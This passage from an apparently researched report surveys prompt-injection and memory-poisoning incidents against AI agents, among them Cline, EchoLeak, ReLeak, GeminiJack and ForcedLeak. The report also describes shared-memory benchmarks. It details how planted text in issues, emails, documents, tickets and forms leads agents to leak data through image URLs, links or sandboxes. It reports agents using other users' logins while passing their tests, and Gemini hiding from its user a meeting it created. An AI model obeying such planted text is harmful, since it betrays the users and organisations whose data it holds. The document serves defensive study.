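There is a good case for this view. GitHub's default credential for a workflow covers only the repository where the workflow runs, so somebody has to supply a broader one before an agent can read the rest of the organisation. Noma's proposed warning about shared keys points to the same cause. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* summarises Noma's general advice, which is also mostly for the companies that build workflows. It says they should keep permissions to a minimum and restrict what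 agents can post in public. GitHub's guidance had recommended minimal permissions before Noma published anything. In June 2026, GitHub had also ended the need for a personal access token, which can carry much of its owner's access, and this removed one reason to put a powerful credential in a workflow. Expert Insights largely sides with GitHub and describes the workflow as "over-permissioned".

None of the settings in Levi's workflow looks reckless on its own. A team might want an agent to answer public issues and to consult related repositories so that its answers are correct. The danger comes from combining the two in a workflow that strangers can influence. The customer also has no simple way to enforce the confidentiality rule. GitHub can check which repositories are private, which files the agent opened through its tools and who can read the comment, so it is much better placed to block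 the comment or hold it for a person's approval.

The customer's configuration made the leak possible, but the product allowed a dangerous combination, so calling GitLost a misconfiguration is accurate but incomplete. It is also less persuasive as a defence because Meged showed a month later that the vendors had not configured their own agents safely.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose maintainers used a Claude-based agent to triage incoming issues. Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the agent ran whenever any GitHub user opened an issue, and that its prompt included the issue's title. The agent could also run commands and read and write files, which is far more access than triage requires.

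Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that text planted in an issue title could take control of this agent. He reported it privately on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without a reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the route from an issue to a release combined three known kinds of weakness: indirect prompt injection, tampering with cached files that workflows share, and poor handling of credentials. The triage agent gave the attacker access to the automation, which they used to obtain a token that let them publish the package as Cline.

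According to Cline's statement in The Hacker News (2026), the incident affected only version 2.3.0, which was available from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline's extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains code editors were not affected. Plushcap's *Post-mortem* summarises the company's own review, which found that the tampered package installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, and delivered no malicious code.

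Aviatrix reports over 4,000 downloads during those eight hours. The number of people affected could be much lower, because automated build systems and repeat installations also count as downloads. Some headlines presented the figure as 4,000 compromised machines.

Khan was an obvious suspect because the attack used his discovery. In an update that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he states that he did not conduct overt testing on Cline's repository. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's publicly visible proof of concept before Khan published his report, and used it to steal secrets from Cline's workflows. If this is right, the attack began before 9 February, and switching off the triage agent after Khan's disclosure would not have been enough, because Cline also had to revoke the stolen secrets.

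SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline eventually revoked the token, removed the triage workflow and changed how it publishes to npm. Releases now use a credential issued for each run instead of a permanent token that a thief could keep and use later.

The same investigation objects to Cline's description of the incident as a low-severity "unauthorized publication". I side with the investigation, because the outcome was mild through the attacker's choice and not through any safeguard of Cline's. The attacker could have put anything in the package, including a program to steal passwords from every computer that installed it. Developers' computers often hold credentials for their employers' systems, so the damage could have spread much further. Cline has a point if severity means the harm that followed, because users got unwanted software that they could uninstall.

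The people who installed version 2.3.0 had never seen the issue or used the triage agent. In the other cases the victim was the agent's user or the organisation that ran it, but here the harm passed through Cline to its customers. A company can therefore be harmed by a supplier's badly protected agent even if it runs no agents itself.

Cline is the only one of these cases with confirmed effects on outsiders, but attackers also post malicious text on GitHub in bulk. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a campaign, found by the security company Radware, of at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments on 61 public repositories. Most appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. They targeted ordinary automation, not AI agents, and worked only where a workflow pasted the text of a post directly into a command. Radware found evidence that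 the commands ran in two cases, but could not tell whether they altered any code. Developers can prevent this attack by keeping strangers' text out of their commands, but they can't keep that text from a triage agent, which has to read it to do its job.

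## What has been shown through shared documents, messages and support tickets?

Somebody usually has to point a coding agent at an issue, or set up a workflow that does, but an office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly finds its own material. When a user asks a question, it searches mail, files, chats and calendars for relevant text. Anyone who can put text in one of those places may be able to influence the answer, even if the user has never seen that text.

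Since August 2024, security companies have demonstrated such attacks on assistants from Slack, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Salesforce and Atlassian, and on a coding agent connected to a Supabase database. Most of the security companies sell protection against these attacks, so their claims about severity deserve some caution, but in most cases the affected vendor fixed something in response.

### How retrieval finds a planted document

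Engineers call the search step retrieval, and the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In a common design, the service splits every document into passages ahead of time. A separate model converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When Alice asks a question, the service converts that too and scores each passage against it, often with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

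s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector for the question and d the vector for a passage. The closer the score is to 1, the better the match. The service then takes the few highest-scoring passages from those that Alice has permission to read,

{d : Alice ∈ readers(d)},

and pastes them into the context window beside her question.

This filter excludes files that Alice does not have permission to open, but it does not check who wrote the files she can open. An email from Bob passes because it is in her mailbox. Whether she has opened the email does not affect its score, so the usual advice to leave suspicious messages unopened does not protect her.

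Bob needs some luck, because his passage has to match a question he hasn't seen and competes with the company's real documents on the same subject. But a message can stay in the index for months, and each question Alice asks is another chance for it to be retrieved.

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does not have to click on anything. The term is slightly misleading here because the victim still has to use the assistant, though a routine question may be enough.

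### Messages and mail

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an early attack on Slack AI, a feature that answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. The attacker, an ordinary member of the workspace, creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts instructions for Slack AI there. Another member later asks Slack AI for an access key they had saved in a private channel. Slack AI searches public channels even if the user never joined them, so it retrieves the attacker's message along with the one containing the key. Its answer includes a link with the key in the URL, and clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

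The user had little chance of noticing the attack. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but here it cited only the user's own. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results either.

On 14 August 2024, PromptArmor reported to Slack that a public message could be used to extract a private one. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient and explained that every member of a workspace can search its public channels, adding, "This is intended behavior." Slack was correct about public channels, but its explanation did not address the reported leak of private messages.

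Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. The company said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attacker needed an account in the workspace, which is why SC Media's headline used the word "insider". On the day of PromptArmor's report, however, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. If an employee downloaded an attacker's PDF from the internet and uploaded it to Slack, the attacker would not need an account. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change but thought such an attack was highly likely to work.

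EchoLeak, an attack that the research group Aim Labs published in June 2025, could be carried out by anyone able to email an employee of a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker didn't need an account, and the employee didn't have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email and act on it with access to the employee's own mail and files. Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and the data was sent out when the image loaded automatically.

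*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defenses that Microsoft already had in place: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed links from answers, and a policy restricting where the page could load content from. The attack got past all three and sent data out through a Microsoft service that the policy allowed. Layers of this kind help less than their number suggests, because an attacker can test against each of them in their own account before emailing anyone.

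Aim Labs named the technique "LLM Scope Violation", which is much the same as Hardy's confused deputy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Aim Security, the group's parent company, rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard scale. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything.

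A similar attack worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that compiles reports from many sources. The security company Radware showed that one email with nearly invisible text could make the agent disclose the contents of a connected Gmail inbox. Radware called the attack ShadowLeak and reported it on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's browser, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it.

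### ReLeak

The team behind EchoLeak went back to Copilot a year later. It now belongs to Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published three new zero-click attacks on 3 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three begin like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when its user asks an ordinary work question. They differ in how the data gets out:

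- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved an Office or PDF document with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's background processing sent it out when it later handled the file.
- Copilot ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access, and the code sent the data directly.

Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. Cato reported all three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the saved-document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, all on its own servers. Cato knows of no customer who lost data.

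Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft did fix the sandbox within about seven weeks at most, compared with roughly four months for EchoLeak, and the other two repairs took twelve to sixteen weeks. But the criticism is fair on the most important point, because Microsoft's protection against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks, and Copilot still could not reliably distinguish an outsider's email from its user's request. Copilot had also gained the ability to save files and run code since EchoLeak. Both features are useful, but each gave attackers a new way to get data out using the same kind of email.

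### Documents

In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's accounts on services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the victim uploads a document containing planted text, formatted so that a person would not see it, and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches the victim's Google Drive for access keys and puts them in the address of an image. The image loads at once, which sends the keys to the server hosting it.

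OpenAI already checked the address of each image before loading it, but Zenity found an address that passed. Checking a website's reputation is much easier than detecting whether the end of an address contains somebody's password. Michael Bargury of Zenity told Wired that OpenAI had quickly introduced measures against the technique.

Reports differ on how much the victim had to do. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* states that sharing a document was enough, but in Zenity's own account the victim uploads the file. If an upload is needed, the attacker has to persuade or trick the victim into uploading the document. Zenity thinks a malicious employee could improve the odds by planting text in every document they can edit, since colleagues often upload long files to get help with them.

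GeminiJack did not require an upload. It affected Gemini Enterprise (Google's assistant for companies) and Vertex AI Search (a Google Cloud product for building search tools). Anyone who could share a Google Doc with an employee, or send them an email or calendar invitation, could plant text. When an employee then ran a routine search, the assistant retrieved the planted text along with the genuine results. The assistant could search any company data the organisation had connected to it, and an image request sent the findings outside the company.

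Noma, which later published GitLost, found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Google had resolved it by November, and Noma published its findings in December. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, reports that Google changed how the system handles retrieved content and separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise. These changes sound like a deeper fix than blocking an image, but Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that Google has not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders can't assess them.

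The "millions of users" in Ticong's headline can only mean people whose employers used the product. Noma's video showed a proof of concept and is not evidence that anyone stole data from those users.

Attackers can also extract data without using a web address. In early 2026 Miggo Security described a calendar invitation containing instructions for Gemini, the Google assistant that helps people manage their schedules. When the user asked about their day, Gemini created a new meeting and wrote private details into it, but told the user only that the time slot was free (Hackread, *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites*). In many companies, the sender of the invitation could see the new meeting. A filter on images and links would not have stopped this, because the assistant leaked the data by creating a meeting, which is one of its normal functions.

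Administrators may also believe they have blocked a route for data theft that is still open. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, the agent that works across Atlassian's ticket system, Jira, and its document system, Confluence. A user uploads a file with hidden text and asks Rovo to organise their tickets. Rovo then adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address and opens it without asking for approval. The attack worked even after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting removed search but not the tool that opens pages.

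A user who returned to the conversation later would see ordinary suggestions about tickets and no trace of the theft. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May and followed up several times over more than two months. Atlassian acknowledged the first report but then stopped responding, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

### Support tickets and web forms

A support queue is more exposed than a mailbox or a shared drive. The company invites strangers to write to it, and staff have to deal with each message, however odd it looks. They usually need access to many customers' records, because any customer may contact them. Their replies also go back to the person who wrote the ticket. Support work therefore meets all three of Willison's conditions, and the private data within reach often belongs to other customers.

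The Supabase demonstration of mid-2025 resembles the example of Bob's ticket. Supabase hosts databases, and its MCP server lets a coding agent query them. The security company General Analysis built a test support system with invented data, in which customers could file tickets and support staff could read only the tables they needed. In the scenario, a developer at the same company as the support staff used Cursor, an AI code editor, with a credential that bypassed those restrictions.

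The attacker filed a support ticket containing planted instructions. When a developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions, opened a private table of access tokens and copied the tokens into the ticket's message thread, where the attacker could read them. General Analysis had carefully restricted the support staff's access, but this didn't prevent the leak because the developer had more access. A company that reviews its support desk's permissions may easily overlook a developer who checks the queue once a week.

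Willison pointed out that the read-only mode of Supabase's server would have stopped this leak, because the agent could no longer write to the ticket. Read-only access did not help in GitLost, since the workflow had a separate permission to post comments. It would also not protect a Supabase user whose agent can send email. Supabase also surrounds query results with a warning to the model not to follow instructions inside them, but acknowledges in its documentation that this is not foolproof.

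In June 2025 Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. An outsider submits a ticket through the public portal, and a support engineer asks an AI assistant, connected through Atlassian's MCP server, to handle it. The assistant uses the engineer's permissions to collect internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider reads it. The outsider never connects to the MCP server and doesn't need to know the company uses one.

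Cato advised customers to give these tools as few permissions as possible and to block or flag any call that creates or edits something. Flagging every edit would slow the assistant's replies to tickets. Neither demonstration involved a real customer's data.

Some planted text arrives through web forms. SecurityWeek describes Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's website for people such as conference attendees to fill in. Salesforce saves each answer in the company's customer database. In ForcedLeak, Noma's attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the planted text sat in one of these records until an employee asked the agent about it. The agent could read other records in the database and send their contents out in a web request.

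Salesforce restricted which websites could receive such requests, but a domain on the approved list had expired, so anyone who registered it could receive them. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 and reported it on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for the agent on 8 September and that Noma published on 25 September. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce said its patches prevent agents' output from going to untrusted addresses, but did not say that agents had become less likely to follow instructions in a web form.

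By April 2026 researchers were again reporting data leaks from Agentforce, and from Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the leaks as realised harm because the weaknesses "were exploited in practice". A researcher's successful test would also fit that description, so the entry is weak evidence that any company lost data.

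### What the fixes changed

The attack on Alice's support desk has five steps: writing, fetching, obeying, acting and leaving. The fixes for the published cases interrupt different steps.

| Case | Who could write the text | How the data left | What the fix or advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | A member of the workspace | A link the user clicked | Slack did not explain its patch |
| EchoLeak | Anyone with the user's email address | An image | Microsoft did not explain its patch |
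| ChatGPT connectors | The author of an uploaded file | An image | Leaving: OpenAI acted against the technique |
| GeminiJack | Anyone who could share a file or send an email or invitation | An image | Fetching, apparently: Google changed how the system handles retrieved content |
| Supabase | A customer filing a ticket | A message on the ticket | Obeying: a warning around query results. Acting: read-only mode |
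| Jira Service Management | Anyone using the public portal | A message on the ticket | Acting: customers should block or flag edits |
| ForcedLeak | Anyone filling in a web form | A web request | Leaving: only trusted addresses |
| ReLeak | Anyone with the user's email address | An image, a saved file or running code | Leaving, apparently: three separate patches |
| Rovo | The author of an uploaded file | A web request | No fix when PromptArmor published |

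No vendor tried to stop attackers from planting text, since a company can hardly stop strangers from emailing it. GeminiJack is the only case where the vendor seems to have changed how planted text reaches the model. The known fixes for ForcedLeak and the ChatGPT connectors each closed one outbound channel and left the earlier steps of the attack unchanged. The ReLeak fix was probably similar, because Microsoft patched the three outbound channels on three different dates.

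Closing a channel that leaks data is still worthwhile because ordinary software can enforce the block every time, however persuasive the planted text is. For example, a page that loads no outside images cannot leak data through them. Vendors can also close a channel quickly.

Leaks are hard to prevent because a capable assistant has many channels for sending data out. For example, in June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack in which a user clicked a malicious link and Copilot's answer sent data out through Bing, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Within about two months, Cato reported another way to send Copilot data out through Bing. The two attacks started differently, but both relied on a Microsoft service that would fetch an address no matter who supplied it.

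This problem is harder for support desks because the data leaves through the reply. Salesforce can refuse to send data to an unknown website, but a help desk has to answer its customers. It can still apply the confidentiality rule to each reply before sending it.

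## Can one user's input persist in shared memory or spread between users' agents?

In most published attacks, the agent read the planted text and acted on it in the same run. But many agents keep notes between runs, and a planted instruction that gets into those notes can affect people who never saw the ticket or email it came from. Experiments published since November 2025 have shown this in two setups.

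In one arrangement, a single agent serves many people from shared state. OpenAI's Slack agents, for example, have one memory per channel. Bob tells the agent something, the agent stores it, and the stored information later changes what the agent does for Alice. In the other arrangement, Alice and Bob have separate assistants with private memories, and the assistants cannot contact each other. Bob's assistant writes a report, Bob sends it to Alice, and Alice asks her assistant to read it. Anything Bob's assistant put in the report can then end up in the memory of Alice's assistant.

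A platform can do more to prevent one user's input from affecting another user through a shared agent than through shared files. It can identify which user was speaking when the agent stored each note, so it can give each user a separate memory. This doesn't solve the problem of shared files, because separate assistants already have separate memories, and no operator would want to stop their users from exchanging files for ordinary reasons.

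### One agent for a whole group

Patlan and colleagues call the attack on a shared agent "cross-user poisoning". The attacker is an ordinary member of the group, who can send the agent messages but cannot edit its history or use anyone else's account. Suppose Bob asks the agent to put a certain link in every future reminder. The agent agrees, and the exchange stays in the history it reads before each reply. When Alice later asks for a reminder, it contains Bob's link. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's chosen actions at any later turn while serving someone else.

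Their test framework, MURMUR, turns existing single-user tests into group conversations. For example, a flight booking becomes a conversation between two people, one who knows the travel dates and one who has the payment details. The set has 50 airline tasks with three attacks, 40 office tasks with six attacks and 21 Slack tasks with five. Pairing each task with each attack from the same environment gives 495 combinations. A language model plays the users. Each simulated user sees only the messages about their own task, much as people in a busy channel ignore the rest, but the agent reads everything.

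The researchers first measured how often an attack affected a single task by another user. They then ran one attack with five tasks to see how far its effects extended. The run counts below combine the three environments, with 103 runs per model.

| Model | Success with one task | Success with an input filter | Runs with at least one of five tasks affected | At least four affected | All five affected |
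|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 103 | 87 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 72 | 44 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 69 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 35 | 8 | 7 |

The weakest model was the hardest to poison, probably because it was the worst at remembering and applying a rule. Claude Sonnet 4 applied the attacker's rule to at least one other user's task in every run. Patlan and colleagues attribute the problem to training that teaches models to distinguish the developer, the user and the assistant, but not one user from another.

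The input filter scans for injected instructions, but more than half of the attacks that succeeded without it still worked on every model except the smallest. A stricter filter would be impractical because users of a shared agent are supposed to give it instructions.

Poisoning worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in 98% of the Slack tests, while ordinary injections with the same goals, placed in tool results, succeeded less than 4% of the time on the Slack and office tasks. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the ordinary injections used standard templates from 2024, which developers have had time to train against, while the poisoning messages claimed an authority their sender did not have. A platform that reliably identifies the sender to the model could remove some of that advantage. All four models date from 2025, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

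The researchers also tested two live products, using their own accounts on their own Discord server. Continua, an assistant for group chats, had safeguards against carrying one user's instructions over to another. The researchers got past them and placed their link in another user's reminder. ElizaOS, a framework for agents that can handle cryptocurrency, keeps one memory across several platforms. When somebody requested a payment on X, an earlier message on Discord caused the agent to send the money to the attacker's account. The paper describes the currency as real, but the transaction it documents was on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no value.

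As a first defence, Patlan and colleagues used a small model to sort users into groups by task, and let the agent read only the history of the group it was serving. No attack succeeded in any of the three environments. The share of tasks completed fell from 81% to 67% on Slack, where the sorting sometimes cut the agent off from information it needed, and changed little in the other two. The defence doesn't protect a user from an attacker working on the same task, so the result only shows that the attackers in the test were in different groups from their victims. An attacker with several accounts might also be able to join several groups.

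### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can mislead an agent even if every user means well. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about patient records. One user asks for the number of patients last year. The agent takes this to mean the calendar year and correctly answers 0. A second user asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers 2, which is right for that user, and stores the exchange. A third user then asks the original question and gets 2, with no hint that the agent has used the second user's definition.

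To measure this, the researchers (a different team from the one that tested models on conflicting requests) ran each later request under two conditions. In one, the agent had its usual shared state S. In the other, it had S⁺, which was S plus one earlier exchange with another user. They used only requests that the agent answered correctly with S, so they could attribute a wrong answer with S⁺ to the added exchange. They repeated each pairing three times.

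The tests covered MURMUR's Slack environment and EHRAgent, an agent that writes code to query hospital databases, which was tested on two sets of hospital records. The added exchange changed the result in 57% of runs on Slack, and in 60% and 71% of runs on the two sets of records.

These figures show that GPT-4o often applied a stored convention that looked relevant, regardless of which user had set it. In one Slack test, a user agreed with the agent that the general channel was for official announcements. Another user later asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was the general channel, and the agent posted it in a smaller one. The figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a real office, because the researchers wrote the 34 earlier exchanges by hand so that each would cause a checkable error if the agent reused it, and they chose later requests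 on related subjects. They also tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each exchange before it was stored, keeping the reusable facts and removing personal preferences, local definitions and special procedures. If the model could not separate the two, the system stored nothing. The rate on Slack fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital records it fell less, from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%.

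The hospital agent did worse because its memory also held code. Each record contained a question, some background knowledge and the program that had answered the question, which the agent used as a model for later programs. The cleaning step could delete a sentence asking for costs in whole numbers but leave the rounding function in the program. A more careful cleaner might find a single function like that. But some conventions, such as counting each patient once instead of counting every occurrence, shape the whole program and can't be removed by deleting one line. For these conventions, cleaning lowered the rate only from 44% to 41% on one set of records and from 64% to 50% on the other.

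The user often has no way to notice. On one set of hospital records, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers that looked normal, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. A screener for malicious text would not catch them either, because the second user's definition of "last year" is not malicious and was correct when they gave it. Catching them requires information about whose definition it is and which task it belongs to. Yang and colleagues suggest storing this information with each record, as a provenance label would, and checking a record again before using it for someone else.

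### Another user's password

A shared memory may also hold login details. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, distinguish three events that a security review could easily run together. Another user's login reaches the agent's prompt (E), the agent acts with it (B), and the other person's account changes (S). In their simulated environment, the probability of harm is

Pr(S) = Pr(E) × Pr(B | E) × Pr(S | B).

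The environment, AppWorld, has 99 invented users with accounts on apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. The researchers put 763 past logins from all of these users into one memory and let the agent retrieve five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, the notes included another user's login, but the agents rarely used these logins. A DeepSeek model used another user's login in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

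A review that counted only exposed passwords would therefore have greatly overstated the danger, because Pr(E) was high but Pr(B | E) was low. The agents performed much worse in a stress test. The researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's, worded as a record from the agent's previous sessions. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, used the wrong login in 80 to 94% of runs, and the other person's account changed in up to 43% of runs.

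In one of these runs, the agent used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and it passed all nine of the task's official tests. Across three models, So and colleagues found 29 runs that passed while using somebody else's account. A developer who tests only whether an agent finishes its task would miss all of them.

When each note named the account's owner in the sentence about the login, the number of runs with misuse fell from 92 to one out of 305. A tag with the owner's name at the end of the line stopped the misuse completely in Grok 4.7 but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 5, which still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs. On memories with no wrong logins, naming owners reduced the number of completed tasks by three to five per model.

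The protection depends on the name being correct. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, misuse returned, and in some versions it reached about the same level as with no name. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the name from the authenticated session and using it in addition to access control. Only giving each user a separate memory eliminated the exposure.

The stress test is a worst case in one simulated environment, and the researchers do not use it to estimate how often misuse happens in practice. Its starting condition may not be so rare, however, since every login retrieved from the shared memory belonged to someone else for 79.5% of the required apps. Seeing several candidate logins seems to have made the agents more cautious. When given only the top note, worded as the user's own record, the DeepSeek model used another person's account in more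 than half of its runs.

### Private facts among colleagues

Unlike a password, which has one owner, much office information is appropriate for one purpose and not for another. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 scenarios in which colleagues use a shared system to assign work, schedule events or make similar decisions, and none of them is trying to steal anything. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which users may know it. To schedule a meeting, for example, an agent needs to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the colleague has a medical appointment.

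The second label is the set readers(x) from the confidentiality rule, so the benchmark measures how often models break that rule when nothing enforces it. In one design, each user's agent starts with only that user's information, and the agents message each other. Even with a strong instruction to protect privacy, the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague ranged from 10% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 34% with Kimi K2.5.

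These rates may overstate the leakage for two reasons. The researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. Human annotators agreed with the labels on who may know what in only 81% of cases, so some of the counted leaks may be facts that a reasonable person would have shared. Even so, depending on the model and the design, 80 to 100% of runs either leaked something or failed to collect a fact that the task needed.

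Gupta and colleagues then gave the agents memory, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had a private store and could also read and write a shared one. The total share of restricted facts that reached the wrong users rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the prompt asked for privacy. The agents also collected more of the facts they needed. They put less inappropriate information in their messages, but the leaks had shifted to memory because the agents were asking each other for less and reading more from it. A company that audited only the messages would have missed these leaks and wrongly concluded that memory made the system safer.

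The models were more likely to leak personal facts that were connected to the task or seemed to be. In a test with a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, 36% of the private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the reason for an absence, and 43% of the facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision. Telling a model to keep personal matters private is of limited use if it already withholds the obvious ones but often discloses less obvious ones.

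The scenarios are synthetic and each covers a single task. Agents in real use often keep memories between tasks, which gives private facts more chances to reach the wrong person.

### Separate assistants that share only files

Giving each user a separate memory would prevent many of these failures, but it doesn't isolate users who send each other documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether planted text can spread through shared documents. It simulates 36 workflows in settings such as customer support, healthcare and home life, with three to twelve people who each have their own assistant. The attacker plants text containing a goal in one file that one assistant will read. The goal may be as harmless as preferring a brand of soft drink or as serious as repeatedly running software the attacker chooses.

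For the text to spread, an assistant must store the text's goal in its memory and later write it into an unrelated file. Another user must then ask their own assistant to read that file, and the second assistant must store the goal too, so that the cycle can repeat. The attacker does not control the later tasks or who reads which file.

The paper counts each assistant in the chain as a hop, starting with the one that read the original file. If H is the furthest hop that a run reaches, hop survival is

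S(h) = Pr(H ≥ h).

| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | S(1) | S(2) | S(4) | Estimated chance of continuing after each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

Many chains stopped only because the simulated workflow ended. The last column corrects for this by estimating the chance p that a chain continues after each hop, so that S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹. The models look fairly similar at the first hop, but small differences in p compound over later hops. With GPT-5.6 Luna, half of the surviving chains stop every two hops. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate, losing half would take more than 30 hops, which is far more than the simulations could test.

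A few widely read files caused most of the spread. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted files, the goal reached 60 to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. More than half of the affected assistants passed it to nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections trace back to it.

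An assistant that read an affected file usually adopted the goal, so the spread was limited mainly by how often people opened such files. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, because the files would still be shared and the assistant might read another one later. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests screening the most widely shared files first, which seems sensible given these numbers, though the researchers did not test it.

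The main experiments also relied on the assistants being able to send files to an outside service run by the attacker, which kept the planted text intact from one hand-off to the next. Between 96 and 100% of affected assistants sent files to it, so their users' documents leaked as well. A platform that allows connections only to approved addresses would block this version of the attack. The assistants would then have to pass the text on from memory alone, and it degrades with each hand-off as they summarise and paraphrase it. OpenClaw, the agent software used in these experiments and installed by the tampered Cline package, lets an assistant fetch from any public website by default.

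The researchers also tested an existing classifier that checks, before an assistant stores a memory, whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every memory that contained the main attack and wrongly flagged four of 24 harmless ones. The result is encouraging, and the check needs no change to the model. But the test was small and covered only one distinctive attack, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could try to word an attack to avoid detection. Wrongly blocking one in six harmless memories would also annoy users if that rate held in practice.

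The headline figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The users were simulated and their tasks fixed in advance, all the assistants ran on one harness, and everyone in a workflow used the same model. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model separately, though cost made them give up on Grok 4.6 before they had a version that met their standard. A real office with several different products would be a harder target. Still, the simulated assistants were doing ordinary work, reading files, keeping notes and writing documents when their users asked.

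### Self-replicating injections in OpenAI's training

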